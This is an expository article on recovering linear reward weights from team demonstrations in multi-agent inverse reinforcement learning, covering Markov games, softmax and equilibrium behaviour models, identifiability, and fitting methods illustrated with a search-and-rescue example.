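# Recovering linear reward weights from team demonstrations: what can be identified, and what tests against known weights show

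## The problem: weights, features and joint behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent values from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone writes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects a high total. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem to machine-learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

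Much of the work since then has concerned a single agent. Team demonstrations are harder to interpret, because each member's choices also reflect what it expects the others to do. An explorer who walks away from an injured person may care little about rescues, or may doubt that the medic is coming. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of foraging animals, gives this mixture of preference and expectation as the reason inferring rewards from interacting agents is hard.

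### A team task as a Markov game

A simulated search-and-rescue task illustrates these terms. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) built it to test their method in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*. A medic and an explorer move around a grid of locations, some of which hold victims. Searching a location reveals whether it holds a victim. Triage prepares a victim for evacuation, which succeeds only if both agents evacuate from the same location at the same step. The medic can move, search, triage, evacuate, wait and call for help. The explorer can only move, search and evacuate.

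The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means where the two agents are and what they have established about each location. An *action* is what one agent does in one step, and a *joint action* is what all of them do in that step, such as "medic triages, explorer moves left". A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action the agent could take. A *joint trajectory* is a step-by-step record of the states and everyone's actions. The analyst has only a collection of these trajectories to work from.

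A *Markov game* puts these pieces together. In the version that Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it consists of

- a number of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ when the agents take joint action a in state s;
- a distribution over starting states;
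- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1;
- a reward function for each agent.

The discount factor γ determines how much a later reward counts now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 now. In the inverse problem, everything on the list may be known except the last item.

### Features, weights and counts

Without further assumptions a reward function could assign a separate number to every combination of state and joint action, which is far too many to learn from a few dozen trajectories. The usual remedy is to assume that the agents care about a short list of measurable things. A *feature*, written φ, is one such measurement, for example "a victim was evacuated at this step" (1 if so, 0 if not). Agent i's reward is then a weighted sum,

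R_i(s, a) = w_i · φ(s, a) = w_i1 φ_1(s, a) + w_i2 φ_2(s, a) + …,

and the vector w_i holds its *reward weights*. Recovering the reward means recovering w_i.

Wu and colleagues gave their explorer three features: searching an unknown location (weight 0.25), evacuating a victim who is ready (0.50), and a measure of its distance from a teammate who has called for help (0.25). The third measure has to increase as the explorer gets closer to the teammate for its positive weight to draw the explorer in. The weights make an evacuation worth two searches, and an analyst hopes to recover ratios like this from the trajectories.

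*Feature counts* are the totals of each feature over a trajectory, or the averages of those totals over many trajectories. If the explorer searches six locations and takes part in three evacuations, its counts for those two features are 6 and 3, and they contribute 0.25 × 6 + 0.50 × 3 = 3 to its total reward. Because the reward is linear, the counts are all one needs in order to score a whole trajectory under any proposed weights. (With discounting, each occurrence enters the count multiplied by the appropriate power of γ.)

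The drawback is that the analyst chooses the list of features. If the explorer is avoiding one dangerous corner of the building and no feature measures danger, no choice of weights can represent that.

### Whose reward?

In the simplest case, the team shares one reward, so there is a single weight vector w to recover. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such a setting, in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is.

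More often, each agent has its own reward. In the rescue task, the medic puts 0.63 of its weight on evacuation and 0.06 on searching, while the explorer puts 0.50 on evacuation and 0.25 on searching. These rewards are broadly compatible, but the definition of a Markov game also allows rewards that conflict, as in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

An individual reward may also include concern for others. This can be represented through the features, as with the explorer's response to a call for help, or by adding a share c of the partner's reward to the agent's own, so that the explorer's weights become w_E + c w_M. With the second method, different motives can produce the same weights. Suppose the explorer's own interest is only in searching (weight 1 for a search, 0 for an evacuation), the medic's is only in evacuations (0 and 3), and the explorer cares about the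 medic's reward as much as its own (c = 1). The explorer then acts on the weights 1 and 3, as would an explorer who doesn't care about the medic's reward but whose own weights are 1 and 3. No amount of watching this pair can distinguish the two explorers, because both act on the same weights.

### Why the best action depends on the partner

In a single turn of the task, a victim is ready to leave, and each agent must either join the evacuation or go off to search. Suppose each agent gives its own search a weight of 1 and a completed evacuation a weight of 3. In each cell below, the first number is the explorer's reward and the second is the medic's.

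| | Medic evacuates | Medic searches |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer evacuates | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Explorer searches | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The *value* of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking it. Since both agents choose at once, the explorer has to average over what the medic might do. If it expects the medic to evacuate with probability q, evacuating is worth 3q and searching is worth 1, so evacuating is better only when q is above one third. The explorer's best action can therefore change while its weights stay the same. In a longer task, the medic's actions also help determine which states come next, so whether a trip to a distant corner is worthwhile depends on whether the medic will have a victim ready by the time the explorer gets back.

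To fit weights, then, an analyst needs some assumption about how the agents' policies are related. The classical assumption is *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The turn above has three equilibria: both agents evacuate, both search, or each evacuates with probability one third, which leaves the other indifferent between evacuating and searching.

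Real agents are less exact than this. A *softmax policy* allows for errors and makes large errors rarer than small ones. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β is the *inverse temperature*. If the explorer expects the medic to evacuate with probability 0.9, evacuating is worth 2.7 to the explorer and its other option is worth 1. It then evacuates 58% of the time at β = 0.2, 85% at β = 1 and practically always at β = 5. At β = 0 it picks either option with equal probability.

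The notation for this parameter varies between papers. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call it precision and write it λ, while Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use λ for its reciprocal, so a larger λ means more randomness. The second usage comes from reading the same softmax formula as the exact behaviour of an agent that makes no mistakes and maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy (the randomness) of its policy.

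When every agent plays a softmax response to the others' actual policies, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995). In the example with β = 1, both agents evacuate with probability 0.80 at this equilibrium. Against a partner who evacuates that often, evacuating is worth about 2.41 and searching is worth 1, and a softmax agent facing those values evacuates 80% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that such equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero.

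Noise does not always remove the ambiguity about which equilibrium the agents are in, although Freihaut and Ramponi write that entropy regularisation guarantees a unique one. The example has only one equilibrium at β = 1, but at β = 4 it has three, with evacuation probabilities of about 0.02, 0.24 and just under 1. Uniqueness therefore needs to be checked for the particular game and β.

### What perfect data could settle

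In IRL, an analyst infers policies from trajectories and then weights from policies, and can fail to recover the weights at either step. Koopmans (1949) drew the same distinction for economics in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, where the analyst first infers the probability distribution that produced the observations and then uses that distribution to infer the quantities that describe behaviour.

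Errors in the first step are *estimation error*, and more data reduces them. Suppose the analyst repeatedly observes the single turn above, at β = 1, to estimate how often the explorer evacuates. The standard error is about 0.08 after 25 observations and about 0.008 after 2,500.

Identifiability matters at the second step. The weights are *identifiable* if perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine them. Suppose the analyst knows β and the exact evacuation probability for both agents. The analyst can then work out that evacuating is worth 1.41 more to the explorer than searching. Weights of 3 and 1 produce that gap, since 3 × 0.804 − 1 = 1.41. But a weight of 1.76 on evacuation and none on searching produces the same gap, so observing more turns would not distinguish the two.

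Cao and colleagues separate the same two steps for a single softmax agent. Given long enough observation, the observed frequencies of actions and transitions converge to the agent's policy and the transition rule, but even a perfectly known policy does not determine the reward. For games, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which the equilibrium policies determine the reward. When those conditions fail, it treats the answer as a set of possible rewards.

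A reward can be identified only up to changes that never affect behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in different units, so an agent that maximises its reward behaves identically under both in every environment. Anyone claiming to have identified a reward should therefore state which changes they are disregarding. Weights are usually identified up to a common positive scale, so the aim is to recover their ratios.

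### Three meanings of "recovering the reward"

How much any of this matters depends on what the analyst wants the weights for.

One aim is to build an artificial explorer that behaves as the observed one did, in the same building with the same medic. This does not require the true weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm reaches performance close to the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Either of the weight vectors above would be enough, since the explorer evacuates 80% of the time under both.

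A second aim is to predict what the agents will do when something changes. Cao and colleagues argue that finding some reward that fits is not enough for this. For example, two weight vectors that the old data could not separate predict different behaviour if the explorer gets a new partner who it knows never joins an evacuation. With weights of 3 and 1, attempting an evacuation is worth 0 to the explorer and the alternative is worth 1, so it makes the futile attempt 27% of the time. With weights of 1.76 and 0, both options are worth 0, so it tries half the time. Still, the analyst only needs weights that predict correctly in the settings that will actually come up, and vectors that agree across those settings are equally good.

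The third aim is to learn what the agents value. For Ramachandran and Amir, knowing the reward can be a goal in itself, as when someone wants to elicit a person's preferences, and Amin and Singh also treat identifying the reward as the goal. This aim is the most demanding because agreement in behaviour is no longer enough. The analyst has to rule out every competing weight vector, up to scale, including those that predict equally well in every setting tried so far. An analyst who settled on weights of 1.76 and 0 would wrongly report that the explorer does not care about searching. Even the correct weights, 1 and 3, do not show whether the explorer wants evacuations for itself or for the medic's sake, which would matter a good deal to anyone about to pair it with a different partner.

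Zhang and colleagues look for a representative set of rewards that is compatible with the demonstrations, and they explicitly do not claim to have found the unique true reward.

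## Fitting the weights to team trajectories

Nearly every method for recovering reward weights works the same way. The analyst chooses a list of features and a model of how the team acts, such as softmax agents who know each other's policies. A program then computes how a team with some candidate weights would behave under that model, compares that behavior with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps until the difference is negligible.

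The features and the behaviour model stay fixed during fitting, so the loop cannot correct a bad choice of either. Methods differ less in their adjustment rule than in their behaviour model.

### The feature-matching update

The usual rule comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over joint trajectories would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. The principle picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond those counts. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for several players. If the players' actions fully determine the next state, a joint trajectory τ has probability

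p(τ | w) = exp(w · μ(τ)) / Z(w).

Here μ(τ) is the vector of the trajectory's feature counts, w is the vector of all the players' weights, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · μ(τ)) over every possible trajectory. Dividing by Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Fitting means finding the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrated trajectories is

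L(w) = w · μ_demo − log Z(w),

where μ_demo is their average feature count. Differentiating log Z(w) gives the sum of p(τ | w) μ(τ) over all trajectories, and that is the average feature count the model predicts. So

gradient of L = μ_demo − μ_predicted.

If the team completes more evacuations than the current weights predict, the weight on evacuations goes up. L is concave, so small enough steps lead to its highest value.

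When chance also affects the next state, the simplest extension multiplies each trajectory's probability by the probabilities of its transitions. This makes lucky transitions more likely than they really are, as though the agents could control chance outcomes. The *maximum causal entropy* version avoids this by computing a softmax policy backward from the last step, then running the policy forward through the true transitions to get the predicted counts. The update is still the demonstrated counts minus the predicted counts.

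Suppose an analyst watches 100 rounds of the single turn from the previous section, in which each agent either joins an evacuation or searches. Both agents evacuate in 64 rounds, only the explorer does in 16, only the medic does in 16, and both search in 4. True weights of 3 for a completed evacuation and 1 for an agent's own search produce roughly these frequencies at the quantal response equilibrium with β = 1. The team averages 0.64 completed evacuations and 0.40 searches per round.

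The fit starts with weights of zero, which make all four joint actions equally likely, so the model predicts 0.25 evacuations and 1 search per round. The gradient is (0.64 − 0.25, 0.40 − 1.00) = (0.39, −0.60). With a step size of 1, these numbers become the new weights. The model now predicts 0.51 evacuations and 0.59 searches, which closes about two thirds of each gap between prediction and demonstration.

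### One controller for the whole team

That calculation treated the team as a single decision-maker that picks a joint action. This is the simplest behaviour model to fit. It needs no equilibrium and can represent teammates who coordinate closely, so it suits a team that follows a dispatcher or agrees on a plan by radio.

One drawback is the number of joint actions, which is about 60 million for ten agents with six actions each. Another is that the fit cannot identify each agent's own weights. If two agents both care about evacuations, only the sum of their evacuation weights enters the formula, so any split of that sum predicts the same behaviour.

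The weights can also be badly wrong when the agents in fact decide separately. If the analyst keeps updating in the example, the weights converge to 0 for an evacuation and −1.39 for a search. These weights exactly match both feature counts and the frequency of each joint action, yet they imply that the agents don't care about evacuations and dislike searching. A single controller that valued completed evacuations would make the two agents' choices correlated. Because the observed choices are independent, the model can fit them only by giving completed evacuations zero weight and using a negative weight on searches to account for how few there are.

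### One agent at a time

The alternative is to give each agent its own fitting problem. The analyst first estimates the partners' policies from the data, simply by recording how often they take each action in each state, or by fitting a smooth function when there are too many states to count. Then the analyst averages over what the partners do. For agent i, the *partner-averaged features* are

φ̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) φ(s, a_i, a_−i),

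where a_−i is the partners' joint action, π_−i is their estimated policy, and the sum runs over all their possible actions. The same averaging turns the transition rule into one that depends only on the agent's own action. What remains is a single-agent problem, and the feature-matching update applies to it directly.

In the example, the medic evacuates in 80% of rounds, so an explorer who tries to evacuate completes 0.8 evacuations per round on average, while one who searches completes 1 search. With weights of 3 and 1, a softmax explorer facing this medic evacuates 80% of the time, as observed. This model is at least compatible with the truth, unlike the single controller.

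The reduction takes little computation because it doesn't require solving a game, and the computation grows with the number of agents instead of the number of joint actions. It also avoids guessing which equilibrium the team is in, because the data already come from one.

The reduction depends on the estimated partner policies, including in states the team seldom visits. An explorer may avoid the far corner because of what the medic would do there, and if the two never go there, the trajectories contain no record of it. The reduction also assumes that the explorer's expectations about the medic are correct. Wu and colleagues relax this assumption by fitting agents who hold beliefs about their teammates. A softmax fit recovers only the product of β and the weights, so analysts usually set β to 1 and interpret the weights as ratios.

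### Solving for an equilibrium at every step

An analyst can instead compute an equilibrium for each set of candidate weights and compare it with the data. All the agents' policies then follow from the weights, so the fitted model can predict what the whole team would do if the task changed. A model that holds the partners' policies fixed can't predict this, because the partners would adapt too.

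This approach takes a lot of computation because it solves a full game at every iteration, which is partly why Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025) chose a different one in *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*. The game may also have several equilibria. With β = 4 and weights of 3 and 1, the evacuation turn has three, each with a different set of predicted feature counts. A small change in the weights can make the equilibrium that the fit is tracking disappear.

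The update also needs correcting, because the difference between demonstrated and predicted counts leaves out how the agents respond to each other. Raising the weight on evacuations makes each agent evacuate more often, which makes evacuating more attractive to the other. In the example at β = 1, a small rise in both agents' evacuation weight shifts the equilibrium almost twice as far as it would shift the behavior of an agent facing a fixed partner. An exact gradient has to account for this movement of the equilibrium.

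Two-player zero-sum games with entropy regularisation avoid the problem of multiple equilibria because they have only one. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives an algorithm for this setting that learns rewards from observed actions in both one-shot and sequential games. A team whose members largely want the same thing is nearly the opposite of this setting.

### Correlated play and regret

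Teammates often coordinate without a single controller choosing all their actions. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, modelled this with *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. The players' utilities are linear in known features, with a shared weight vector w.

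The method measures behaviour by its *regret*, the average amount a player would gain from a rule such as "whenever you would search, evacuate instead". Regret is linear in the weights because utilities are. In the 100 rounds above, that rule would give the explorer 0.16 more evacuations and 0.20 fewer searches per round. With weights of 3 for evacuations and 1 for searches, the explorer would gain 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28 per round, the amount it loses through its occasional mistakes.

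Since w is unknown, Waugh and colleagues require predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour under *every* possible w. They prove that this is equivalent to a set of linear constraints, whose solutions form a polytope (a region with flat sides). The points in this polytope are distributions over joint actions, not weight vectors. The method selects the distribution with the highest entropy. The dual of this optimisation assigns a weight vector to each possible deviation, and Waugh and colleagues suggest averaging these vectors to estimate w.

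If the analyst assumes that the players make no mistakes, regret can constrain the weights directly, because each rule gives an inequality that w must satisfy. But an error-free agent chooses both options only when it is indifferent between them. In the example, the rule above and its reverse therefore leave only weights that make an evacuation worth 1.25 searches, although it is actually worth 3.

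The method is attractive because it needs little data for prediction. The number of observations required grows logarithmically with the number of deviations times the number of features. Waugh and colleagues tested it on seven simulated drivers with four routes each, which gives 16,384 joint outcomes but only 84 ways for one driver to swap one route for another. The drivers cared mostly about travel time and slightly about fuel. The method's predictions were close to their best after 16 observations, whereas estimating the outcome frequencies directly took about 10,000 observations to do better. The learned model also predicted behaviour better than a logistic model did in four altered versions of the game, including one with a new highway.

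All these scores measure how well behaviour was predicted. Waugh and colleagues set the drivers' preferences themselves but do not compare them with the estimated weights. In a longer version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) describe their focus as estimating behaviour, "the only observable quantity", and the abstract no longer lists recovering a reward function among the aims. It seems right to read the results as estimates of behaviour.

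### Continuous control

Physical teams, such as two people carrying a table, choose forces rather than actions from a list. Control engineers call the problem of inferring reward weights from such a team's behaviour an *inverse dynamic game*, and usually work with costs to minimise, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

Inga and colleagues adapted the maximum-entropy fit to three behaviour models:

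- In the *Pareto* version the players cooperate to minimise the sum of their costs, which is the single controller again.
- In the *open-loop Nash* version each player commits at the start to a whole sequence of controls.
- In the *feedback Nash* version each player's control depends on the current state. The analyst estimates the other players' control rules and substitutes them into the dynamics and features, as in the one-agent reduction.

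There are infinitely many continuous trajectories, so Z(w) becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Inga and colleagues approximate the cost by a quadratic function around the observed trajectories, which makes the integral tractable.

They tested the fits on a simulated beam that two players tilt to control a rolling ball. The features are the squares of the quantities in the table. The open-loop fit used trajectories from an open-loop Nash equilibrium, and the cooperative fit used trajectories from cooperating players with the same true weights.

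| Weight on | Player 1: true | Open-loop fit | Cooperative fit | Player 2: true | Open-loop fit | Cooperative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball position | 20 | 19.70 | 10.12 | 1 | 1.03 | 10.12 |
| Ball speed | 1 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Beam angle | 1 | 2.35 | 0.60 | 10 | 9.97 | 0.60 |
| Beam turning speed | 1 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Own torque | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

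The open-loop fit gets the large weights nearly right but is much less reliable on player 1's small ones. In a linearised version of the task, the feedback fit gave player 1 a weight of −0.375 on beam angle, when the true weight is 1. Measurement noise also affects the Nash fits more than the cooperative fit. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the largest error in the reproduced controls was 1.7% for the cooperative fit, 29% for the open-loop fit and 38% for the feedback fit.

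When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, there is a more direct route. In such a game a set of *coupled Riccati equations* links each player's costs to its best feedback rule. They are coupled because each player's best rule depends on the others' rules. Günther and colleagues first estimate all the rules from the trajectories by least squares. With the rules known, the equations separate, and each player's unknown costs θ_i satisfy a linear system

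M_i θ_i = 0,

in which the data determine the matrix M_i. If θ_i has p entries and M_i has rank p − 1, the solution is unique up to scale. This gives the analyst something most methods lack, a test of whether the data settle the weights that can be run before trusting them.

The test is hard to pass because it requires, among other things, that each player can push the state in every direction independently. The players at the beam would fail it, since each has one torque for four state variables. Günther and colleagues used an example with two state variables and two controls per player, and reproduced the average trajectories to within 0.01% when they used all 500 time points. They conclude that the method recovers the costs accurately. They had set the true costs themselves and could have compared the recovered costs with them, but for this step they report only errors in trajectories.

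Costs are harder to identify when they change over time. For example, a driver may care more about collisions when another car is near. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025) allows every player's costs to differ at every step. Its three-player numerical example has 13 unknowns and 4 equations per player per step, so the same policy is consistent with many different costs. The paper's algorithm picks one solution. The paper bounds how far the costs estimated from a limited number of trajectories can be from those the algorithm would pick given the exact policy, but the latter may themselves be far from the true costs.

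### Rewards learned by neural networks

When nobody can write down good features, a neural network can learn the reward from raw states and actions. MA-GAIL, an early multi-agent imitation method of this kind, trains a *discriminator* for each agent, a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's actions from the learner's. The learner improves until the classifier can no longer separate the two and outputs one half everywhere, at which point it contains no usable reward.

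MA-AIRL was designed to fix this. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a_i | s)), with f = g(s, a_i) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g estimates the reward, and the network h absorbs potential shaping, a change to the reward that does not affect behaviour. An analyst who wants weights can restrict g to a weighted sum of features.

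The behaviour model is also new. The agents take turns redrawing their actions, each time as a softmax response to the others' actual current actions, until the joint distribution settles. Yu and colleagues call the result a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. It can differ a lot from a quantal response equilibrium. In the evacuation turn, with weights of 3 and 1 and β = 1, both agents search in 22% of rounds under this model and in 4% under quantal response equilibrium. The new model is convenient to fit because the analyst can maximise each agent's probability of acting as it did given what the others did, without a formula for the joint distribution.

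Yu and colleagues report rewards "highly correlated" with the true ones. The survey *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the test tasks as cooperative navigation and communication and a competitive game of keep-away. Correlation rightly ignores scale, but it can also stay high when the weight on a rare event is badly wrong, because a rare event adds little to the variation in reward. According to *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many later methods build on MA-AIRL or its predecessor.

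MAMQL, a more recent method from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025), returns to the one-agent reduction. It trains a network for each agent to estimate the value of that agent's actions, averaged over what its partners do. These values determine a softmax policy, so there is no need to train the learner against a classifier. The partner-averaged reward is then the value of an action minus the discounted value of the next state.

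This last step does not determine a unique reward. Suppose the analyst learns that trying to evacuate earns the explorer 2.4 on average when the medic joins 80% of the time. The reward could be 3 when the medic joins and 0 otherwise, or 2 when the medic joins and 4 otherwise. MAMQL estimates the full reward by regression with a penalty term, so the penalty determines part of the answer. Linear features reduce the ambiguity. If "an evacuation was completed" is the only relevant feature, failed attempts must earn 0.

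Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in a gem-collecting grid world, the cooking game Overcooked and a four-car intersection. At the intersection, its policies earned an average reward of 1.71, against 1.72 for the demonstrators, but in Overcooked they earned only 13.2, against 24.3. The mean squared error of its learned rewards was 3 to 300 times lower than that of the other methods. MA-AIRL did poorly in these tests, earning about 2 per agent in the gem game, against 14.4 for the demonstrators. The tasks differ from those of 2019, so MA-AIRL's poor performance here doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does make that result harder to rely on.

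These scores are hard to use for someone who wants weights. The true reward in the gem game amounts to two weights, 1 for a gem of one's own colour and 6 for a shared one, so the recovered ratio would be the natural result to report. Mean squared error penalises a reward that is exactly twice the true one, even though both represent the same preferences. The demonstrators in that game had also trained with an extra reward for approaching shared gems, so it is not entirely clear what the right answer would be.

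### Imitation without weights

An analyst who only needs a team that behaves like the demonstrators does not need to recover the reward. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, worked out how much data imitation takes in *linear Markov games*. They assume that each agent's reward and transitions, averaged over its partners' demonstrated policy, are linear in known features of the state and the agent's own action. The value of every action is then also linear in those features.

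Their simplest method fits a softmax policy to the demonstrated actions by maximum likelihood, aiming for an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to d C²/ε², where d is the number of features and C measures how poorly the demonstrations cover the features that a deviating agent would encounter. If such an agent could reach situations unlike anything in the data, C is very large or infinite. An interactive method still works in that case because it can query the demonstrators about what they would do in any state it reaches. The number of queries depends on d, not on the number of states.

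In a 3 × 3 grid game with 72 states, the simple method fitted the training data perfectly with two of three feature sets but still learned policies that an opponent could exploit. The interactive method succeeded with both of those sets.

None of this produces reward weights. The fitted parameters describe the values of actions, which combine immediate rewards with expected future rewards. Even the reward vector in the linearity assumption need not be the agent's w_i, because the assumption only has to hold against the partners in the data, and a different partner could require a different vector. But the coverage problem also applies to learning reward weights, because demonstrations that never show how an agent behaves in some kind of situation give little direct evidence about what it wants there.

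### A converged fit can have the wrong weights

The feature-matching methods update the weights until the predicted feature counts match the demonstrated ones. A match shows only that the fitting has converged, so the weights may still be wrong.

The cooperative fit for the beam reproduced the observed motion to within 1% and the controls to within 0.3%, but it gave both players a weight of about 10.1 on ball position, when one player's true weight was 20 times the other's. Inga and colleagues explain that maximum entropy favours neither player, and add that the sum of the two players' weights resembles the true sum. This holds for ball position, where the fitted sum is 20.2 and the true sum is 21, but not for beam angle, where they are 1.2 and 11. Their proof that the estimates are "unbiased" doesn't rule out such errors, because it concerns the expected cost of the resulting trajectories,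 not the weights.

The same thing happens in the evacuation turn, even with a suitable behaviour model, because different weights fit the explorer's choices equally well, as the previous section showed. Suppose the analyst fits only the explorer's weights and knows the medic's 80% exactly. Starting from weights of 0 and 0, the update converges to 0.68 for an evacuation and −0.85 for a search. From 1 and 1 it converges to 1.77 and 0.03, and from the true weights of 3 and 1 it barely moves. All three fits predict 0.64 completed evacuations and 0.20 searches by the explorer per round, exactly as observed. The gradient is zero at each of them, so only the analyst's starting guess determines whether the fitted explorer likes or dislikes searching.

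## Why different weights can produce the same behaviour

Several weight vectors can fit the same behaviour even when the agent works alone and the analyst knows its policy exactly. Partners add further ambiguities, but most of the problem already arises with a single agent.

### An agent that makes no mistakes

Suppose a lone rescuer must choose one of three routes through a building. The north route allows 6 searches and 1 evacuation, the central route 4 and 2, and the south route 0 and 3. The rescuer always takes a route with the highest total reward, given weights w_s for each search and w_e for each evacuation, and it always chooses the central route. Preferring the central route to the north route means 4w_s + 2w_e ≥ 6w_s + w_e, so w_e ≥ 2w_s. Preferring it to the south route means w_e ≤ 4w_s. An evacuation is therefore worth between two and four searches, and observing the same choice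 again would not narrow that range.

The *feasible set* contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For linear rewards, each alternative policy contributes one inequality,

w · (μ_observed − μ_alternative) ≥ 0,

where each μ is a vector of expected feature counts. If w satisfies all the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of w, so the feasible weights form a cone with its tip at zero. Zero itself always belongs to the cone, because every policy is optimal for an agent that wants nothing.

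The cone of feasible weights can also change abruptly. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes a one-step task in which every state offers the same two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the agent takes the first action in every state, any weight from zero upwards is feasible. If it takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so only a weight of zero is feasible. An analyst who has missed a single state can't tell which set is correct. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that learning the feasible set can take at least as many observations as there are states.

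One proposal is to grade each reward by how much worse the agent's policy does under it than the best policy. If the agent acts optimally for a weight of 1 in all but one of 1,000 equally likely states, that weight implies an average loss of only 0.001. It is outside the feasible set, but it describes the agent much better than a weight of −1, which implies a loss of 0.999.

### What a softmax agent's mistakes reveal

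A softmax rescuer would sometimes take the north or south route, and the frequencies would show how much worse those routes are by its weights. In any state s,

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a. In the three-route example, these gaps would determine both weights, given β. In a task with many steps they are less informative, because an action's value combines its immediate reward with everything that follows.

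Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and pick any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′, makes π the agent's softmax policy and v its value function. It is the only reward that does so for that π and v.

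The proof is short if one treats the softmax agent as maximising reward plus an entropy bonus. Its value function then satisfies

v(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the first sum runs over actions. Substituting the reward above gives Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). The action probabilities sum to 1, so the right-hand side of the first equation reduces to v(s), as required. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this equation has only one bounded solution, so v really is the value function. The softmax of Q is π, because v(s) is the same for every action and cancels.

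The analyst can therefore choose one number freely for each state. In a grid of 25 cells with four actions, a reward table has 100 entries. The policy supplies 75 independent probabilities, since the four in each cell must sum to 1, which leaves 25 numbers free, one per cell.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives R = (1/β) log π, which assigns higher reward to actions the agent was already more likely to take. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this reward because it can be computed directly from an estimated policy. An agent with this reward does not need to look ahead, but it behaves identically to the real rescuer, who may be crossing the whole building to reach one victim at the far end.

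Two rewards built from different choices of v differ by c(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′), where c is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over next states. Conversely, any two rewards that produce the same softmax policy differ in this way, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) that the ambiguity is the same for an agent whose values leave out the entropy bonus.

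### A rank check for linear rewards

Requiring the reward to be linear in the features removes much of this freedom, because most shaping terms are not weighted sums of the features. With three features in the 25-cell grid, the analyst has 3 unknown weights, 25 unknown values and 100 equations.

To write these equations down, let F_a be a table with one row per state, containing the features φ(s, a) of action a. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, and I the identity matrix. The formula of Cao and colleagues becomes, for each action,

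F_a w − (I − γT_a) v = (1/β) log π(a | ·).

Stacking the equations for all the actions gives one linear system for w and v. Its matrix M has a block of rows [F_a, −(I − γT_a)] for each action. The system has at most one solution when the columns of M are linearly independent, that is, when M has rank d + |S|, the number of features plus the number of states. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) combines the same kinds of blocks in a condition for experts in two environments, and M is the single-environment version.

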